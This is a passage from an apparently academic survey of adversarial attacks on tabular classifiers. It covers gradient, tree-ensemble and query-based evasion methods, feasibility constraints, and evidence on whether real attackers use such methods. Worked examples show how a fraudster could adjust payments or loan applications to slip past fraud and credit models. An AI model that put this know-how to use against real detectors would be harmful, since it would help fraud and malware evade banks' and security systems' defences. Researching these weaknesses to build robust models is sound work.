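The first term falls as the model gets closer to predicting the label $t$ that the attacker wants. The second term penalizes the change, with a separate weight $v_j$ for each column $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Ballet and colleagues use the strength of the correlation between each column and the label as a stand-in for the expert's judgement. Suppose income has a weight of 0.6 and pets a weight of 0.05, with both columns scaled to run from 0 to 1. Raising income by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.06, while raising pets by 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.025. If either change would get the loan approved, LowProFool favors the second, although it is five times as large.

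The attacker minimises $g$ by gradient descent. After each step he clips every column to its range in the data. At the end he keeps the version with the smallest weighted change among those that changed the prediction.

Ballet and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four public credit datasets and attacked 250 test rows per dataset. They compared LowProFool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with DeepFool, an image attack that searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary. The last two columns of the table compare the average size of LowProFool's successful changes with the average distance from a row to its nearest neighbour in the data.

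| Dataset | LowProFool success | DeepFool success | FGSM success | Size of LowProFool's change | Distance to nearest row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.344 | 0.490 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.061 | 0.199 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.710 | 0.374 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.124 | 0.659 |

An attack succeeds here if it changes the predicted label in either direction, whether or not the model was right before. DeepFool, which was designed for images, succeeded on practically every row, so these networks were easy to fool even without a method made for tables. Ballet and colleagues took FGSM's failure as a sign of its limits outside images. DeepFool also uses gradients, so FGSM probably failed because it takes one large step.

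LowProFool had no fixed budget, so the size of its changes matters more than its success rate. On three datasets the average change was smaller than the gap between two neighbouring applicants, but on Australian Credit it was almost twice that gap. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's, but 20% to 60% smaller by the weighted measure, as expected, since LowProFool minimises that measure and DeepFool doesn't. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later compared attacks on five datasets using other measures, and ranked LowProFool the least subtle of three attacks without a fixed budget. Among other things, LowProFool made larger changes to columns whose values vary little.

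The experiment also used simpler data than a real credit table. Ballet and colleagues dropped every column whose categories had no natural order and treated whole numbers as continuous, so an altered applicant could have 2.4 dependants. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) counted only altered rows that obeyed their datasets' rules. Under that restriction, LowProFool lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on phishing, credit and botnet data.

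### Fitting projected gradient descent to a row

To use projected gradient descent (PGD) on a full table, an attacker has to adapt it to each type of column. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, call their adaptation TabPGD, and it forms one stage of a larger system that also enforces rules between columns. Its basic step is

$$x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha\, R \odot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\right),$$

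where $R$ contains the range of each column, its highest possible value minus its lowest. The attacker thus moves every column by the same fraction of its range. Say amounts run from 0 to 10,000 euros and account ages from 0 to 20 years. With $\alpha = 0.001$, one step moves the amount by 10 euros and the account's age by about a week.

The budget uses the same scale. Ben-Tov and colleagues mostly allow changes of up to a thirtieth of the range, which here comes to 333 euros and eight months. However, a single extreme value can stretch the range. If the largest payment were a million euros, the same budget would allow every payment to change by about 33,000 euros.

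TabPGD rounds columns of whole numbers to the nearest integer. An attack that rounds after every small step may make no progress, since 40 becomes 40.2 and then 40 again. It has to keep track of the unrounded value between steps or take larger steps. Some columns cannot change under a tight budget. For example, if the budget is a thirtieth of the column's range, a column of whole numbers needs a range of at least 30 to change by one.

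One-hot columns, where rounding also cancels small steps, need different treatment. In TabPGD, the attacker adds up the gradients for each of a category's columns over successive steps before changing the category, then puts the 1 in the column with the largest total. If the totals for employed, self-employed and unemployed are −0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the entry becomes (0, 1, 0), which is valid. The distance budget covers only columns whose values have an order, so a switch from unemployed to employed uses none of it.

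Some networks represent each category as a learned vector instead of a one-hot block. To attack these networks, Ben-Tov and colleagues take a gradient step on the vector, then choose the category whose vector is nearest to the result.

After these adjustments, the attacker clips the row to the permitted ranges and the budget and tests it on the model. He stops as soon as the model makes a mistake.

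### Three small trees

These adaptations don't work against trees, whose output is constant between thresholds. For example, a fraud detector might consist of three trees with one split each. It adds their scores and flags a payment as fraud when the sum is positive.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above 100 euros | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Hour before 5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| New device | +0.5 | −0.3 |

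A payment of 103 euros at hour 3 from a known device scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = +0.6, so the detector flags it. At 102 or 101 euros the score is the same. The gradient is zero, so PGD would leave the payment unchanged. At 100 euros the payment crosses a threshold in the first tree, which now gives −0.4 instead of +0.6. The total drops to −0.4, and the payment passes.

Waiting until 5 o'clock would not have been enough, because a payment of 103 euros from a known device at that time still scores +0.1, the lowest score this detector can give any payment above 100 euros.

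Sometimes the attacker needs to make two changes together. The same payment from a new device scores +1.4. Lowering the amount to 100 euros brings the score to +0.4, and waiting until 5 brings it to +0.9. Neither change is enough on its own, but together they bring the score to −0.1.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

The toy detector has only eight combinations of answers, so an attacker can check them all, but real ensembles often contain hundreds or thousands of deeper trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that even finding some input with a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

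Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into an ensemble. The puzzle has $N$ conditions, each with three true-or-false variables joined by "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets all of them. Each condition becomes a tree that gives +1 if the assignment meets it and $-N$ if it does not. A single failure makes the sum negative, so the ensemble can give a positive score only if the puzzle has a solution.

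Ensembles trained on real data may be easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues search them with a mixed-integer linear program, a problem in which a solver minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions and some variables must be whole numbers. For the three trees, let $a$, $h$ and $d$ equal 1 if the amount is above 100, the hour is before 5 and the device is new, and 0 otherwise. The score is then $a + 0.5h + 0.8d - 0.9$. The original payment has $a = 1$, $h = 1$ and $d = 0$, and the attacker solves

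$$\min\; (1-a) + (1-h) + d \quad\text{subject to}\quad a + 0.5h + 0.8d - 0.9 \le 0,$$

with each variable equal to 0 or 1. The objective counts how many of the three answers change. The solution is $a = 0$, $h = 1$, $d = 0$, which means lowering the amount and leaving everything else alone. If the attacker cares about the size of the change, he gives each term a different weight, for example 3 for the amount because the threshold is three euros away.

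Deeper trees need an extra variable for each leaf. Constraints ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is active, that it matches the answers on the path to it, and that the answers are consistent (an amount above 200 is also above 100). The solver then rules out whole groups of combinations that cannot beat the best one found so far. When it finishes, no smaller change exists. PGD cannot guarantee this for a neural network.

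Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on 100 test inputs that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the neural network had the same error rate on clean data, 0.25%. Yet boosted trees and random forests were fooled by the smallest changes, whether measured by the number of altered features or by any of three distances. The researchers computed the smallest successful change exactly for the trees but only approximately for the neural network, which may therefore be more fragile than it looked. The approximation cannot explain the whole result, because they also computed exact values for two linear models, and those held up better than the trees.

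Their inputs, however, were images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. They chose images partly because each pixel can vary independently, which is often untrue of the columns in a table. The experiment shows that tree ensembles can be brittle, but it does not establish how brittle they are on tabular data.

The exact method can also be very slow. Kantchelian and colleagues offer a faster method that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most, and they use it to generate examples for training a hardened model. For the payment from the new device, it would lower the amount first and then switch to a known device.

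Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, start with a row that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original. They describe a row by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, and change one leaf at a time. In the toy detector, the attacker might begin with a 20-euro payment at noon from a known device, which scores −0.9. The closest payment to the original with the same leaves is 100 euros at hour 5. Changing the second tree's leaf lets him move the hour back to 3, and the payment still passes, with a score of −0.4. Changing the first tree's leaf would get the payment flagged, so he stops at 100 euros and hour 3, the same answer the exact method gives.

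This search can miss the best answer, but it is much faster than the exact method. On HIGGS, a table of particle-physics measurements with 10.5 million training rows, the exact method took 52 minutes per row and the leaf search took 0.036 seconds. The average change was the same for both methods to three decimal places.

### Attacks that need only scores or labels

Both methods require a copy of the trees. An attacker who can only query the model learns much more from scores than from labels alone. Suppose the fraudster delays his 103-euro payment to 5 o'clock. If the detector returns scores, he sees a drop from +0.6 to +0.1 and knows the delay helped. If it returns only "fraud" or "honest", he gets "fraud" both times and can't tell that it helped.

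In Cube, one of the score-based attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attacker repeatedly shifts a few randomly chosen columns as far as the budget allows and keeps the change if the score moves in his favour.

The fraudster can measure the distance to the boundary using only the detector's labels. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) choose a direction, move along it until the label changes, and then narrow down where the change occurs. By lowering the amount, the fraudster might find that 93 euros passes. He then repeatedly halves the interval between 93 and 103. The detector passes 98, flags 100.50, and passes 99.25 and 99.88. After these four queries, he knows the threshold to within about 60 cents.

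After measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction, the attacker tilts the direction slightly, measures again and moves towards directions that bring the boundary closer. The label jumps between two values, but the distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so he has a slope to follow even on tree-based models.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on boosted trees for HIGGS a year before LowProFool. The average straight-line distance between the original and the altered row was 0.346 after 4,229 queries per row and 0.170 after 29,598, so seven times as many queries halved the change.

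Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of query attack with the exact method and with their own method. They scaled every column to run from 0 to 1, so their results can be read as percentages of a column's range. The table gives the average size of the largest change to any column. SignOPT (a later version of Cheng and colleagues' attack) and HSJA use only labels.

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf search | Cube (scores) | SignOPT (labels) | HSJA (labels) |
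|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.2% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Diabetes | 5.6% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Forest cover | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| HIGGS | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The size of the change needed to flip a label is more informative here than the success rate, because an attacker with no limit on that size can nearly always succeed. The usual limit for images is about 3.1% of the range. By that standard, boosted trees are very fragile on HIGGS and somewhat fragile on the forest data. Fooling the diabetes model takes a change nearly twice the image limit. Fooling the breast cancer model takes a change seven times the limit, or 22%, which is not slight for a medical measurement.

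In these four datasets the necessary change shrinks as the training data grow. Four are too few to show that size is the cause, and the difference could also come from how much the classes overlap. (The exact figures for the two largest datasets rest on only 50 rows each, because of the running time.)

Query attacks show that hiding the model gives limited protection. The better of the two label-only attacks needed changes about 1.4 times as large as the minimum on diabetes and 2.3 times on HIGGS. Access to the model's scores usually helped, although Cube, which uses them, did much worse than the label-only attacks on breast cancer. None of these attacks required whole numbers to stay whole.

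### A few decisive columns

Tables and images differ in how an attack adds up. Consider a linear classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight $w_j$ and sums the results. If the attacker may change every value by up to $\varepsilon$, the most that he can shift the score is

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by about 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003. With the same weights and budget, a table of ten columns allows a shift of only 0.003. The table's weights would have to average about 3 to allow the same shift as the picture. An attacker can exploit an image's signal, which is spread over thousands of pixels, by pushing all of them slightly in the right direction. In a small table, the attacker needs columns with large weights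 or thresholds that happen to be close.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained two linear models, one with a method that pushes most weights to zero and leaves the rest large. This concentration of weight made it clearly easier to fool than the other. Their tree models were even easier to fool, although trees are highly nonlinear and a common explanation for adversarial examples at the time was that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Where many trees split the same column at the same value, one small step across that value changes all their outputs at once.

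Ben-Tov and colleagues' successful attacks, which had to obey rules mined from the data, also changed only a few columns. On average they changed 15% to 30% of the features, or roughly two to four columns in tables of ten to 13. An expert might not pick the same columns. Ballet and colleagues attribute LowProFool's success to this mismatch, since the attack avoided the columns most correlated with the label and still changed most predictions.

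When a few columns decide the score, the attacker has less to search, but he must be able to change those columns. A fraudster who must move 103 euros in one payment cannot get past the three trees at any hour or from any device. He could send two payments of 51.50 euros instead, and each would score −0.4 at hour 3 from a known device, but an attack that only alters a single row cannot split a payment in two.

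## The case that most published attacks could not be carried out

A fraudster can change the inputs to a bank's model only indirectly, by making payments, opening accounts and filling in applications. The bank's software computes the inputs from those. Most of the attacks described so far change the inputs directly. Sceptics object that often no real payment or application could produce the altered inputs, and that the attacker in the experiments knows far more than a real one would. They also doubt that anyone would go to this trouble when simpler tricks work.

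### From features back to a real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize the first objection in a paper on malware, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They write $z$ for the real object and $\varphi$ for the procedure that turns it into features, so that $x = \varphi(z)$. An attack in feature space finds a change $\delta^*$ that makes the model misclassify $x + \delta^*$. The attacker then needs a real object with exactly those features. This is easy with images, because the attacker can set every pixel separately, but it is usually impossible to invert $\varphi$ for a program or a loan application. Several objects may share the same features, and many combinations of features belong to no object.

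He therefore has to change the object itself, through a sequence of steps $T$, and see what features come out. Other features usually move as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

$$\min_{T}\; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad T(z) \models \Gamma.$$

The function $f_t$ is negative when the model predicts the attacker's target class $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of constraints on the altered object. The attacker must be able to make the changes, and the object must still do its job. An altered fraudulent payment, for example, must still deliver the money. The object must also look genuine to a person who inspects it and survive any cleaning before it reaches the model.

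Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. But if the attacker had already found the feature-space change that fools the model most convincingly, the real version can't be more convincing.

### A loan that cannot exist

Take a loan of 10,000 euros at 12% a year, or 1% a month, which the customer repays in 36 equal monthly instalments. The instalment $M$ follows from the amount $P$, the monthly rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

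$$M = \frac{rP}{1-(1+r)^{-n}} = \frac{0.01 \times 10{,}000}{1 - 1.01^{-36}} = 332.14.$$

Suppose an attack lowers the instalment to 300 euros and changes nothing else. The change is under 10%, and each of the four numbers looks normal by itself. But the record is impossible, because 36 payments of 300 euros do not pay off 10,000 euros at that rate.

To get a real loan with an instalment of 300 euros, the applicant has to change something else. He can ask for about 9,032 euros instead of 10,000. A longer term in whole months would not give exactly 300, because the instalment is 304.56 euros over 40 months and 298.51 over 41. An interest rate of about 5.1% a year would also give 300, but the lender sets the rate.

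If the applicant asks for the smaller loan, the instalment falls by 32.14 euros, as intended, and the loan amount falls by about 968 euros as a side effect. Any column that the lender computes from the amount also changes. For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros a year, the ratio of loan to income drops from 0.33 to 0.30.

Whether this helps him depends on the model. Say a lender refuses every application with a positive score, and the score is

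$$0.02\,M - 0.0005\,P - 1.2.$$

The original application scores 0.44, so the lender refuses it. Changing only the instalment to 300 lowers the score to −0.20, so the attack succeeds on paper. The real application, for a smaller loan of 9,032 euros, scores 0.28, and the lender still refuses it. The smaller loan would have helped the applicant if the model treated larger loans as riskier, but the minus sign before $P$ means that it treats them as safer. That sign could arise if the lender had given its larger loans to safer customers.

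Side effects make attacks harder but not impossible, and Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that works on real Android apps. They attacked DREBIN, which detects malware by checking which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. The attacker picks a component typical of harmless apps, copies code that uses it from one of those apps, along with everything that code needs to run, and inserts it all into the malware. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, they generated thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average, and could evade both DREBIN and a hardened version of it.

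However, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could add code to malware without disabling its harmful functions. A fraudster can similarly surround a suspicious payment with harmless ones, but he has to fund each of them.

### Four kinds of limit

Researchers who attack tabular data often have only the columns, not the real objects they describe, so instead of altering an object, they write down limits that every genuine row obeys. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort these limits into mutability, valid types and ranges, and rules between features. The limits don't cover what the attacker is able to do.

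Mutability constraints limit an attack to the columns that the attacker can change. A loan applicant can ask for a smaller sum but can't change the missed payments the bank already has on file.

Type and range constraints each apply to a single column. For example, a lender that offers terms of 12, 24 or 36 months has no 30.5-month loans. Rounding and clipping are usually enough to avoid such values.

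Some rules link several columns. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attack that lowers the card debt by 2,000 euros must also lower the total by 2,000 or raise the mortgage debt by the same amount. Checking each column separately misses violations of these rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues show an altered record of a phishing page in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which cannot both be true. These rules are the hardest to enforce because someone has to know them and the search has to satisfy all of them at once.

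The attacker's capability covers what he knows, how much he can spend and how often he can try. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount and the shop, and every row he produces is a valid payment. But he doesn't see the model's score, and the bank may block the card after a few refusals. The label-only attack on boosted trees by Cheng and colleagues used more than 4,000 queries per row. Capability overlaps with mutability, because Dyrmishi and colleagues also treat a column as immutable if changing it would cost the attacker too much.

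### How far researchers enforced the limits

Most studies that propose attacks on tabular models take some account of these limits. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that each proposed a new attack. Of these, 44 dealt with feasibility, 8 ignored it and 1 left it for future work. Thirty-eight studies kept to valid types and ranges, 33 respected mutability and 28 handled rules between features, but only 13 did all three.

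The 28 studies enforced the rules in two ways, and some used both. Nineteen did so explicitly, in most cases by moving the altered row back to one that satisfies the rules. The researchers usually wrote the rules by hand from knowledge of the field, but five studies extracted them automatically from the data. Thirteen studies relied on an implicit approach, most often a generative model trained to produce realistic rows, which doesn't guarantee that the rows obey the rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the rows from such models broke the rules.

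About three quarters of the 53 studies therefore left out at least one of the three limits. This supports the sceptics, although it doesn't show that three quarters of the attacks are impossible. Some tables have few rules to break, and Dyrmishi and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers skipped the limits because their data were simple or because the limits were hard to enforce. The review also excluded attacks that change real objects before the features are computed, so the count leaves out some of the most realistic work.

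The studies are more realistic about what the attacker needs to know. Of their 61 attacks, 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. Only 18 studies examined efficiency, such as running time or the number of queries, and one measured success by how much money the bank lost.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Even an attack that obeys every rule may not be worth the effort. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers look for the easiest method that works, which rarely involves gradients. The researchers, who came from universities, Meta and security companies, drew on several kinds of evidence.

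They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that analyses images of web pages. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, until they had found 100 pages that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the name or the logo.

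Apruzzese and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to have used gradients to make these pages, but say they can't be certain, because a finished page doesn't show how it was made. In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The sample is also limited to pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would leave out any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

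Their account of Facebook's spam defences shows what an attacker faces when querying a real system. Facebook checks whether a script is behind an action, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether its behaviour resembles a spammer's, and only then what the post contains. The first check blocks rapid automated queries. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which check stopped him, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Most research on evading spam filters instead assumes a single classifier whose decision the attacker can see.

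Query counts are also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors without looking any different. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries but finished on the last day of the 42-day contest, though they spent some of that time waiting to see how others were doing. The person in third place worked alone and took 12 days. The team with almost 10,000 queries probably automated most of its work and may have spent the least effort.

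The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, thinks the optimisation in an attack takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

Later security papers reach similar conclusions. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented cases in which gradient-based adversarial examples caused harm in deployed systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders attacking a network intrusion detector have no access to gradients, cannot query the detector freely, and must respect strong correlations between features. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews of whether such attacks are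 practical overlooked how modern models change over time.

The evidence that published attacks could not be carried out is weaker for attacks that don't use gradients. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found cases of evasion and poisoning, though fewer than of ordinary security incidents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, much as a gradient attack does with better-chosen candidates. The paper assumes this without testing it, but the search methods for boosted trees show that an attacker who has the model's scores or labels doesn't need gradients.

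Such access may help attackers less in practice than in published experiments. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that these attacks work less well against commercial image services than papers suggest, and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the experiments. *SpacePhish Description and Resources* reports that simple changes to phishing websites, made with almost no knowledge of the detectors, still caused small but statistically significant drops in the detectors' performance. Changes to the features reduced performance more, but an attacker would have to break into the detector to make them.

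Much of this evidence concerns what attackers have done, which doesn't settle what they could do. If blurring a logo stops working, some attackers may turn to harder methods. The evidence also comes from phishing, malware and network traffic, so it has little direct bearing on loans or payments.

### An attacker with five accounts

On graphs, sceptics argue that one attacker can alter only a small part of the network. Suppose a fraudster controls five accounts in a payment network of 100,000. The network has about 5 billion pairs of accounts, and only about 500,000 of them, or one in 10,000, include at least one of his. Metattack and the whole-graph version of PR-BCD choose from all pairs, so most of the edges they add would have to be payments between accounts he doesn't control, which he cannot arrange.

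He can't delete other people's links either, or even his own past payments, because the bank keeps the records. He can create a link by sending money, but a link in the other direction requires someone to pay him.

An attack on a graph's structure usually flips edges and leaves the node features unchanged. In a payment network, though, the bank may compute both from the same transfers, so a new edge would change the features too. Suppose an account has made three transfers totalling 600 euros, and its owner sends another 50 euros to create a new link. The count rises to four and the total to 650 euros, while the average transfer falls from 200 to 162.50 euros. If the attack changes only the adjacency matrix, it describes an account that could not exist, like the loan with an instalment of 300.

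A fraudster also rarely sees the model or the whole graph, both of which PR-BCD's attacker could see. Nettack's influencer attack, in which the attacker controlled only five nodes, was fairly weak and still required the attacker to see most of the graph.

The objection about reach applies mainly to attacks that rewire a whole graph, and less to attacks on one's own account. Nettack's direct attack worked even when the attacker saw only the part of the graph around the target. A fraudster hiding his own account is in a similar position, although Nettack also let the attacker delete edges. Injection attacks suit him too, because he can open a new account without changing anyone else's links.

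### The use of a worst case

Researchers who assume the attacker has full knowledge usually know that few real attackers do. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this a standard worst-case assumption. Pierazzi and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The secret could get out if, for example, a bank employee leaked the model.

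A worst case also limits what weaker attackers can achieve. Let $R$ be the set of altered rows that someone could really produce, and $F$ a larger set that contains all of them. Then

$$\max_{x' \in R} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in F} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a similar result for real objects: an attack on the object can exist only if one exists in feature space under the limits that the object implies. If a complete search of $F$ fools a model on 50 rows out of 1,000, no attacker confined to $R$ can fool it on more than 50. But if the search fools it on 900, the number for $R$ could be anything from 0 to 900. The bound is therefore most useful for models that do well against the search, and ordinary models mostly do badly.

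A failed search for attacks shows that a model is robust to realistic ones only if the search is complete and the set of allowed changes, $F$, contains every realistic attack. Projected gradient descent can miss successful changes, so its failure doesn't show that none exist, whereas the exact method for tree ensembles can rule them out. A small perturbation budget doesn't ensure that $F$ contains every realistic attack. A fraudster who splits one payment into two, or an applicant who asks for half the loan, may far exceed a budget that permits thousands of impossible rows.

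Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may one day target these models. They still see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because defences cost money and a company is more likely to face such attackers.

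## Do feasibility rules protect tabular models?

An attacker whose altered rows must obey the same rules as genuine rows has fewer rows to choose from. Rules can therefore only make an attack harder, but researchers disagree about how much. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules from data, found that most altered rows broke them, and concluded that rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues later used the same kind of rules on the same phishing data. Their system, CaFA, fooled the model on 87.6% of rows without breaking a rule, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier result.

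The 2021 conclusion reversed that of an earlier paper with the same lead author. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports misclassification rates above 95% for attacks that obey the rules. Even an attacker who could change only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time.

### Learning rules from genuine rows

Sheatsley and colleagues built their rule set with an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that needs only genuine rows. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form, deletes each rule that some genuine row breaks, and keeps the rest.

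In the simplest form, a rule specifies one value for each column, and a row must match at least one of them. For example, a table with two columns, employment (employed, unemployed or retired) and employer (named or blank), has six possible rules. If the data contain employed people with a named employer, and unemployed and retired people with a blank, five of the rules fail on at least one genuine row. "Retired or blank", for instance, fails on an employed person with a named employer. The only rule that every row satisfies is "employed or blank", which rejects a retired applicant who names an employer.

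An employed applicant with no employer still passes, although the data contain no such person. To reject this applicant, the algorithm would need rules that can list several values per column, such as "the status is unemployed or retired, or the employer is named". Sheatsley and colleagues prove that if each rule may list all but one of a column's values, the surviving rules accept only rows that are already in the training data. They chose the simplest form of rule because it rejects the fewest rows, which makes it the worst case for the defender.

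They applied the method to two datasets, one of network traffic with 11 columns and one of 10,000 web pages with ten columns, where half the pages were phishing pages. They first grouped the values in continuous columns into ranges. The algorithm kept 5,330 rules for the traffic and 1,995 for the pages. When they learned the rules from the training rows alone, fewer than 2% of the genuine test rows broke any rule.

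### Attacking first and repairing afterwards

Next they ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on a neural network and tried to repair every altered row that broke a rule. They used a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of logical conditions. The solver could change at most 20% of the columns, or two columns in the phishing table, and the rest kept the values the attack had set. It changed the columns whose values satisfied the fewest rules.

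Repairing a row to satisfy the rules can undo the attack. Suppose the model favours pensioners, and an attack changes an employed applicant to retired. The row now breaks the rule because it still lists an employer. If the solver blanks out the employer, the row becomes valid and probably still fools the model. If the solver instead changes "retired" back to "employed", the row becomes valid but the attack is undone.

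Up to 82% of the rows PGD altered broke the learned rules. On the phishing data, repairing these rows restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, partly because some repaired rows no longer fooled the network. The solver also failed to repair about 40% of the rule-breaking rows, and Sheatsley and colleagues counted each failure as a correct classification.

That is a fair measure of this attack, but the rows may have been beyond repair only because PGD changes almost every column at once. The paper's second attack supports this explanation. At each step, it changes only the column with the most influence on the prediction. After ten steps, at most 10% of its rows broke a rule (compared with nearly 60% for PGD), and the solver could repair almost all of them.

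CaFA also attacks first and repairs afterwards, but its attack leaves less to repair. TabPGD, its version of PGD for tables, already keeps whole numbers whole and categories valid. The next stage reduces the number of altered columns. After each run, it gives every column $i$ the score

$$p_i = \frac{g_i\,\delta_i}{R_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss, $\delta_i$ the change the attack made and $R_i$ the column's range. A low score means that the change contributed little. CaFA freezes the column with the lowest score at its original value and attacks again, for up to 30 rounds. The solver then looks for the smallest number of columns it has to change to satisfy the rules.

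On the phishing data, 77.7% of the rows fooled the network and obeyed Valiant's rules before the solver's repair, and 87.6% did afterward. Without the freezing stage, the final figure was 82.5%. A carefully tuned PGD followed by the same repair reached 67.1%. Most of the improvement over tuned PGD thus came from handling each type of column properly.

The comparison with 60.0% is inexact because Ben-Tov and colleagues took that figure from the 2021 paper. They could find no public code, and their own attempt to rebuild the paper's PGD attack reached only 32.4%. They also compared CaFA with tuned PGD on two other datasets, using the same networks and rules for both attacks. On bank marketing data, CaFA succeeded on 87.8% of rows and PGD on 26.9%. On census income data, CaFA succeeded on 83.2% and PGD on 51.2%. Much of the apparent protection from these rules therefore came from testing them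 with a weak attack.

### Rules that catch more violations

Valiant's rules may also be too easy to obey. To test them, Ben-Tov and colleagues took genuine rows from the bank data and changed each one to break one of four rules known to hold there. One of the four is that a client whom the bank has never contacted before cannot have a result from an earlier campaign. The 51,000 rules that Valiant's algorithm had learned caught only 7.9% of the changed rows.

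CaFA therefore normally uses denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint forbids certain combinations of differences between two rows. For loans, one could forbid a loan from having the same term as another, at least as large an amount and at least as high an interest rate, but a lower instalment. To check an altered row, CaFA compares it with a row from the training data. If that row is the 10,000-euro loan over 36 months at 12%, with an instalment of 332.14 euros, an altered row with the same amount, term and rate but an instalment of 300 euros breaks the constraint.

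The constraint rejects different rows depending on which row is used for comparison. The impossible row would pass if it were compared with a 9,000-euro loan on the same terms, which has an instalment of 298.93 euros.

CaFA extracts these constraints automatically and allows a few exceptions to each, so one faulty record doesn't eliminate a useful constraint. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept 5,000 constraints for each dataset. On the bank data, the constraints rejected 75.1% of the deliberately broken rows, but also 11.7% of the genuine ones.

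Under these stricter rules, CaFA's success rate against ordinary neural networks fell to 67.0% on the phishing data, 28.4% on the bank data and 32.5% on the income data. Without any rules between columns, TabPGD had fooled the same networks on 99.8%, 77.1% and 86.6% of rows. When the number of constraints on the bank data was varied, success fell from about 78% to about 30% as the constraints separated genuine rows from broken ones more accurately.

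This is evidence for Sheatsley and colleagues' finding, even though it comes from the paper that disputes it. Part of the drop may be artificial, because rules that reject genuine rows also forbid some changes an attacker could make. The solver may also have missed valid rows that would have fooled the model.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then used CaFA to alter 11 real phishing pages by hand. They were able to make the changes and evade their detector on up to about 55% of the pages. For one page, they had to make the web address one character longer, with one fewer digit, and add an unused email function to the code. The page looked the same and still worked. The denial constraints gave no advantage here over simply changing as few columns as possible, because they did not capture the finer relations between different kinds of links.

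### Building rules into the search

An attacker can also take the rules into account while he searches. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines his problem as finding the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model err and satisfies every rule, with each rule written as an inequality:

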